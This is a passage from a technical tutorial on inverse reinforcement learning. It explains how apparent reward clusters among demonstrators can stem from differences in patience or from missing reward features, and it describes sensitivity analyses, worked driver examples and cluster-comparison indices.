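An analyst can fit two models to the same demonstrators, one with several rewards and a single discount factor, and the other with a single reward and several discount factors. A good fit is weaker evidence for the reward mixture, because a mixture with a flexible reward function can reproduce any difference in patience by giving each group its own reward. The shared-reward model can easily fail to fit, at least in an environment with many real choices, so fitting about as well is stronger evidence for it. It also needs fewer parameters. With six reward features, an extra reward cluster adds six weights, while an extra patience group adds one discount factor.

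The shared-reward model can be wrong in the opposite way, by classifying people as impatient when they actually value the later prize at 1.11. It then predicts that they will wait when the delay is two steps, but they won't. Two-step choices can therefore be used to correct either model, so they are a good set to hold out of both fits.

People may differ in both their rewards and their planning horizons, a case Yao and colleagues leave to future work. One could follow the survey model with separate preference and scale classes, and assign each demonstrator to one reward cluster and one patience group.

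### A sensitivity analysis for the discount factor

The simplest analysis is to refit the mixture with γ fixed at each of several values, such as 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. The values should be closer together near 1 because the planning horizon, roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, grows quickly there, from 10 steps at 0.9 to 100 at 0.99. For each value, the analyst records the number of clusters, their members, and how well the model predicts held-out demonstrators.

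A cluster that appears at only some values of γ probably depends on the assumed patience. But a cluster that appears at all of them may still be spurious, because no single γ fits both patient and impatient people. In the five-step example, a model with γ = 0.9 estimates the later prize's value as 2 for one group and 1.11 for the other. With γ = 0.8, the estimates are 3.60 and 2. The ratio is 1.8 at every γ, so the false difference appears across the whole grid.

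The γ with the best held-out score may also not be the true one. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that when data are scarce, a discount factor below the true one often gives behaviour closer to the expert's. A lower γ allows fewer distinct policies, which limits overfitting. One term in their bound on the loss shrinks as data accumulate but grows with the assumed γ, partly through a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which quadruples when γ rises from 0.8 to 0.9. Another term grows as γ falls further below the true value. If an analyst chose γ separately for each cluster by cross-validation, small clusters might therefore look impatient only because they had fewer recordings.

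A better test lets the discount factor vary between people, as the earlier analysis did for temperature:

1. Give each demonstrator i a personal γ_i, and estimate the distribution of these values across the population. A normal distribution for log(γ_i/(1 − γ_i)) keeps every γ_i between 0 and 1.
2. Refit the mixture with the usual likelihood, counting every step equally. The long-run values have to be recomputed for each discount factor, so it is practical to allow perhaps 20 fixed values of γ and average over them for each person.
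3. Compare the members of the original clusters with those of the new ones.
4. Fit a version with only one reward function, and compare all the models on delays that none of them has seen.

As with temperature, clusters that merge suggest that the experts differ in patience rather than reward, provided the one-reward model predicts the new delays equally well. Clusters that stay separate may reflect a real difference in reward or another error in the behaviour model, such as the assumption that a reward loses the same proportion of its value at every step. Skalse and Abate cite extensive evidence that people discount hyperbolically, so that value falls quickly at first and more slowly later. If a prize of 2 is worth 2/(1 + 0.25d) when it is d steps away, its value is 0.89 at five steps and 0.33 at 20. A constant discount factor that matches the value at five steps gives only 0.08 at 20, so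 recordings with long delays could still produce a false cluster. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) studies a related model with two discount parameters, one for an extra preference for the present. Estimating both requires at least two comparisons that change the future without changing the present.

The analyst should first check whether the recordings contain any information about patience. One way is to take a single cluster, refit its reward at each value of the discount factor γ, and plot the best log-likelihood. If it changes by less than about two units across the grid, the data are compatible with every value tried. This happens if all the choices involve the same delay or if the reward can take any value in every state. With two delays and an unknown temperature, the plot will be flat over a wide range of γ, because different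 combinations of temperature and prize value can match the choices at both delays.

In these cases, whether letting γ vary merges the clusters depends on the priors. The model will favour one shared reward if large differences in patience are likely under the prior, and will keep two rewards if only small differences are. The remedy is to record the same people at three or more well-spaced delays, with the prizes unchanged.

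## Missing features: when extra clusters stand in for something the reward function left out

Clusters can come from differences in temperature and patience, which affect how people act on what they want. They can also appear because the list of reward features is too short. If demonstrators respond to something that isn't on the list, one reward function may not fit all their behaviour. The analyst can then divide the behaviour into more groups or add features to the list. Two methods, from 2012 and 2013, take one approach each.

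### Many groups with very simple rewards

Michini and How (2012), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose to divide the behaviour. Their method puts every single action into a group, instead of grouping whole trajectories or people. Each group has the simplest possible reward function, with a fixed positive reward in one state, called a subgoal, and zero everywhere else. The number of groups is open, as in a Dirichlet process mixture, and the Boltzmann model gives the probability of an action under each subgoal. The fitting has four steps:

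1. Treat every state that the demonstrator visited as a possible subgoal, and compute the long-run value of each action for each subgoal. This slow calculation happens only once.
2. For each group, draw a new subgoal, favouring those that make the group's actions probable.
3. For each action, draw a new group by the usual Dirichlet process rule, weighted by how probable each group's subgoal makes the action.
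4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and keep the grouping and subgoals that come up most often.

In one of Michini and How's tests of the method, on a 20-by-20 grid, the demonstrator had a single reward function, a weighted sum of the distances to six landmarks. The method reproduced the demonstrator's actions about as well as three standard methods that fit one reward function, though its rewards were far simpler. So a good fit with subgoals is no evidence that the demonstrator had several goals.

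In another test, the demonstrator left a starting cell, visited three other cells in order and returned to the start. The three standard methods failed, because someone with a fixed reward for each cell would walk to the best cell and stay there. The new method found all four subgoals. But Michini and How note that a single reward function could also have worked if it had included "temporal elements". In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018) mention that this can be done by adding the last goal visited to the description of the state. The demonstrator then has one reward function, which rewards reaching the next cell in the sequence, so the four subgoals were standing in for a missing memory feature.

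### One reward with richer features

*Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) keeps a single reward function and lets the algorithm build its features. The analyst supplies a list of simple yes-or-no features, such as "on a highway" or "turning left". The algorithm joins them, or their negations, with "and" to make composite features, such as "on a highway and not going straight". The reward is a weighted sum of the composite features.

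The prior on these combinations is an Indian buffet process. Like a Dirichlet process, it sets no limit on the number of composite features, but it allows one simple feature to belong to several of them. It also favours leaving out many simple features. A sampler repeatedly adds, removes or negates simple features and changes the weights, guided by how probable each change makes the recorded actions.

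In a test on a grid of coloured objects, the true reward was 1 near both a first and a second colour, −2 near the first but not the second, and 0 elsewhere. The algorithm described this with four composite features, while an earlier feature-building method needed 21. However, two of the four involved a third colour that had no effect on the true reward, which shows that feature construction can add spurious conditions, much as a mixture model can add spurious clusters.

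Choi and Kim also simulated a driver who goes as fast as possible except near police vehicles. Their algorithm recovered a reward close to the true one. A mixture model without police features would probably have split this driver's demonstrations into two clusters, one hurried and one careful.

Choi and Kim then applied the algorithm to 500 trips by ten San Francisco taxis. On trips left out of the fit, it predicted 86.3% of turns and 48.7% of the route by distance. An older method that used the same simple features but didn't combine them predicted 85.0% and 46.9%, and the shortest path predicted 77.1% and 32.9%. The drivers seemed to prefer main streets to highways, which Choi and Kim attribute to the short trips, which averaged 2.27 miles. Trip length was not one of the features, so a mixture fitted to both short and long trips might separate drivers who like highways from drivers who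 avoid them, even if every driver takes highways on long trips and avoids them on short ones. Choi and Kim fitted one reward function to all ten taxis, so their results don't show whether the drivers' preferences differed.

### Drivers on wet and dry days

Suppose 30 drivers repeatedly choose between a steep road and a flat one that takes two minutes longer. They share one reward function, in which each minute of driving lowers the reward by 1 and taking the steep road in rain lowers it by another 4. The steep road's reward is therefore 2 higher than the flat road's in dry weather and 2 lower in rain. With η = 1, the drivers take the steep road 88% of the time on dry days and 12% on wet ones.

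A researcher films each driver on two days, with ten of these choices per day, but doesn't record the weather. Of the 60 recordings, 40 are from dry days and 20 from wet days. A single reward function that leaves out rain can only predict that everyone takes the steep road 63% of the time, which is wrong for every recording. A mixture of two clusters fits much better, with no penalty for steep roads in one cluster and a penalty of 4 in the other. The researcher might conclude that a third of the recordings show people who dislike hills.

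One reward function with the composite feature "steep and raining" gives the same choice probabilities as these two clusters. Fitting the mixture requires inferring from the choices which recordings belong together, whereas the single reward function uses the weather to distinguish them. *Bayesian shared parameter joint models for heterogeneous populations* (2024) describes a similar substitution in simulated data on people followed over time, where extra classes could compensate when the model left out characteristics that helped determine people's classes.

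Three signs would reveal the error in the drivers' case.

**The same driver changes cluster.** Suppose 14 of the 30 drivers had one wet day and one dry day. Nearly all of them will have a recording in each cluster. If the clusters were stable types of driver, sorting errors would rarely put even one driver in both, because ten choices are enough to tell someone who takes the steep road 88% of the time from someone who takes it 12% of the time. The researcher can see drivers switch only by fitting the mixture to separate recordings and then checking who made each one. Combining each driver's two days before the fit would hide the switching and probably create a third cluster of people who take the steep road about half the time.

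**Weather records predict membership.** Drivers might also change clusters because their goals vary from day to day. The researcher can check this by looking up the rainfall for each recording. The growth-curve studies also used an outside variable to judge clusters, but the test is more convincing here because the weather changes while the driver stays the same. A recording in which rain starts halfway through would be especially useful, since the driver's choices should change at that point.

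**Adding the feature merges the clusters.** A feature for rain alone would not help, because it adds the same amount to both roads and so cannot affect the choice between them. The researcher has to add a feature for "steep and raining". One reward function then fits better than the two clusters by about 38 units of log-likelihood, because the fit no longer depends on inferring which recordings belong together. If some drivers really don't mind steep roads in rain, they may still form a new cluster, but each driver's wet-day recordings should now stay in the same cluster as their dry-day ones.

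### When nobody recorded the condition

Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the data omit blood pressure, standard IRL may infer that B is better and that a quarter of the doctors chose badly.

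Their method estimates how much unrecorded information would be needed to make such decisions look sensible. It fits one reward function to all the trajectories, holds it fixed, and then finds a small adjustment to the reward for each trajectory that makes the actions look close to optimal. The adjustment raises or lowers the reward for particular actions in particular regions of the state space. The adjustment's size is the sum of the absolute values of these changes, and the fit penalises large adjustments.

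In simulated navigation tasks, the average adjustment was 1.2 when one hidden yes-or-no condition controlled a single turn, and 2.7 when two separate conditions controlled two turns. The adjustments fell into two groups in the first task and four in the second, matching the possible combinations of hidden conditions. In intensive care data on low blood pressure, the average adjustment was 13.7 when the model used only the time, 13.6 after adding features that predicted little, and 5.6 with all the recorded features.

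But each adjustment is in effect a separate reward function for one trajectory, so a doctor who really had different priorities would need one too. Because Benac and colleagues assume that the experts share a reward and act nearly optimally, the size of an adjustment shows how much behaviour the recorded features leave unexplained, but not whether missing information or different goals caused it.

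### Plotting simulated choices against each attribute

The analyst still needs to find out which feature is missing. *Check yourself before you wreck yourself* (Brathwaite, 2018) shows how to look for clues by re-examining a 1998 study of car choice by David Brownstone and Kenneth Train. In a survey, 4,654 households each chose one of six vehicles that differed in fuel, body type, price, running costs and other attributes. The simplest model had the same form as the Boltzmann model and gave every household the same 21 coefficients.

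Brathwaite used a version of the posterior predictive check in which plots compare simulated and real choices along one attribute at a time. For example, one plot groups households by the price of a sports utility vehicle relative to their income and shows how often each group chose one.

The overall log-likelihood looked fine, since 52% of the simulated datasets scored below the real one. The detailed plots revealed several problems:

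- The real relationship between relative price and the choice of a sports utility vehicle had a different shape from the simulated one. Seven of the ten plotted points fell outside the range the model expected.
- Households chose regular cars that cost two cents a mile to run 835 times, more often than in 96% of the simulations.
- The predicted probabilities for methanol vehicles were generally unreliable.

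The plots showed a clear misfit at a relative price of 3, so Brathwaite let the effect of relative price change slope there. The misfits also differed between body types and fuels, so the new model let the effects of price, range, running costs and several other attributes vary by body type and fuel. These combinations of attributes resemble Choi and Kim's composite features.

| Measure | Original model | Expanded model |
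|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | 21 | 82 |
| Log-likelihood | −7,391.8 | −7,311.6 |
| AIC, where lower is better | 14,825 | 14,787 |
| Average log-likelihood on a held-out tenth of the data | −741.2 | −739.7 |
| Sports utility vehicle price points outside the expected range | 7 | 2 |

Brathwaite says the new model has 89 coefficients, but the published estimates list 82, which also matches the AIC. The total improvement across the ten held-out tenths of the data is about 15 units, less than a fifth of the improvement on the data used for fitting. By BIC, which penalises extra coefficients more heavily than AIC, the original model would be better by about 355 points. The plots showed real misfit, but the repair probably added more coefficients than necessary.

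The changes affected the policy results more than the fit. Brathwaite examined what would happen if large petrol cars became 20% more expensive. Brownstone and Train's preferred model, which let tastes vary between households, predicted that these cars would lose about 12% of their market share. The largest relative gains would go to large petrol trucks (8%), station wagons (6%) and vans (6%). The expanded model predicted a loss of about 8%, and the largest relative gains would go to small electric vans and compact natural gas station wagons (about 3% each). A government hoping to reduce pollution would therefore draw opposite conclusions about the price increase from the two models.

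The better features may not have caused this reversal, because the expanded model also removed the variation in tastes. Without that variation, the model predicts that buyers who give up a large petrol car will spread across the other options in proportion to their existing appeal. This is the independence property that failed in the food-choice experiment. If some households particularly like large petrol vehicles, they would switch to another one more often than the model predicts. A model with both the new features and varying tastes would show how much each change contributed, but Brathwaite did not fit one.

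For demonstrators, the same kind of plot can include variables that are not in the reward function, such as the date, the hour or the weather. This can reveal a missing feature even when a spurious cluster has improved the model's overall fit. In the rain example, new recordings simulated from the two-cluster mixture would show drivers taking the steep road 63% of the time on both wet and dry days, because the mixture assigns clusters without regard to the weather. The real figures are 12% on wet days and 88% on dry days. The simulation must draw a new cluster for each recording instead of reusing the inferred one, which already reflects the weather.

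### A sensitivity analysis for features

An analyst can test how far the clusters depend on the chosen features by changing the list:

1. Before looking at the clusters, write down the features and combinations that could plausibly matter. With 20 features there are already 190 possible pairs, so subject knowledge has to narrow the choice.
2. Drop each current feature in turn and refit the mixture. If dropping a feature that is known to matter creates a new cluster, that cluster shows what a missing feature looks like in these data.
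3. Add the candidate features and combinations, singly and together, and refit with the same settings each time.
4. Compare each new grouping with the original one.

The usual measure for step 4 is the adjusted Rand index, which counts pairs of recordings. *Unifying Information-Theoretic and Pair-Counting Clustering Similarity* (2025) sets out the quantities it needs. Let A be the number of pairs that share a cluster in the first fit, B the number that share one in the second, T the number that share one in both, and M the total number of pairs. Then

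ARI = (T − AB/M) / ((A + B)/2 − AB/M).

AB/M is the value of T expected by chance, given the cluster sizes. The index is 1 if the groupings are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance.

A single score can mislead because very different changes to the clusters can produce it. In the rain example, adding the right feature merges clusters of 40 and 20 recordings into one, so A and T are both 970, B and M are both 1,770, and the index is exactly 0. Randomly reshuffling the recordings among clusters would also give a score of about 0.

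The index can also stay high when a small cluster disappears. Suppose 100 recordings form clusters of 48, 48 and 4, and a refit divides the four recordings equally between the two large clusters. The index is still 0.92. *Understanding partition comparison indices based on counting object pairs* (Warrens and van der Hoef, 2019) shows that such indices mostly reflect agreement on the large clusters and can be broken down into scores for individual clusters.

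The analyst should therefore report what happened to each cluster. A simple score for each old cluster is the number of recordings it shares with the best-matching new cluster, divided by the number that belong to either. In this example, the large clusters score 0.96 and the small one 0.04. Listing the features that made each cluster disappear also helps. A cluster that survives every plausible addition is more likely to reflect a real difference in reward, although it may still depend on a feature nobody thought to include.

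### Features that identify the person

Adding features can also hide a real difference between people. Suppose ten of the drivers dislike hills in all weather and the other 20 don't. The feature "steep, and the driver is one of these ten" would let one reward function fit everybody, but only by relabeling the difference. An analyst wouldn't add that feature deliberately, but an algorithm that builds combinations of features could find a close substitute, because the street where a trip starts, the age of the car and the usual departure time may together be almost enough to identify a driver.

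Medical researchers have met the same problem in programs that diagnose people from sensor data. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with four people. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. If the program was trained on other recordings of the same people, it can identify each person by their speed and diagnose all four correctly without learning anything about the disease. It does no better than guessing on people who were not in its training data.

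Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, measured this effect by shuffling the diagnoses between people, with all of a person's recordings given the same false label. A program trained on the voices of 22 people still typically scored 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It did no better with the true diagnoses, so it had learned mainly to recognise the speakers.

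An analyst can adapt this test to demonstrators by giving each driver another driver's full set of values for a suspect feature. If the shuffled feature merges the clusters as well as the real one does, the feature is merging them by identifying individual drivers.

Another protection is to leave whole drivers out of the fit, as the labyrinth studies did with whole mice. In Saeb and colleagues' test on recognising activities such as walking and sitting, the error rate with two people was 2% when the training data included both people and 27% when it did not. But Little warns in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* that leaving out whole people does not solve every problem. For instance, if people with older cars tend to dislike hills, the car's age will help to predict new drivers' choices too. Car age would also pass the shuffling test, because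 shuffling would break its link with disliking hills.

A stricter requirement is that the feature must explain changes in the same person's behaviour. Alfò and Rocci (2026), in *Omitted covariates bias and finite mixtures of regression models for longitudinal responses*, describe a way to separate such changes from differences between people. For the drivers, it would give

log odds of taking the steep road = a + β(x_it − x̄_i) + (β + δ)x̄_i + u_i.

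Here x_it is 1 if driver i's day t is wet and 0 if it is dry, x̄_i is the share of the driver's days that are wet, and u_i is the driver's remaining personal tendency. The coefficient β compares the same driver on wet and dry days, while β + δ compares drivers who had more wet days with drivers who had fewer. In the rain example, both are −4. If rain had no effect but the researcher happened to film more wet days for drivers who dislike hills, β would be about 0 and only β + δ would be negative, so merging the clusters would be a mistake.

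This comparison works only if the feature varies within each person's demonstrations. If each driver uses the same car in every recording, the researcher cannot tell from the data whether the car affects the choice of road or only indicates what kind of person is driving. The researcher could find out by lending some drivers a different car.
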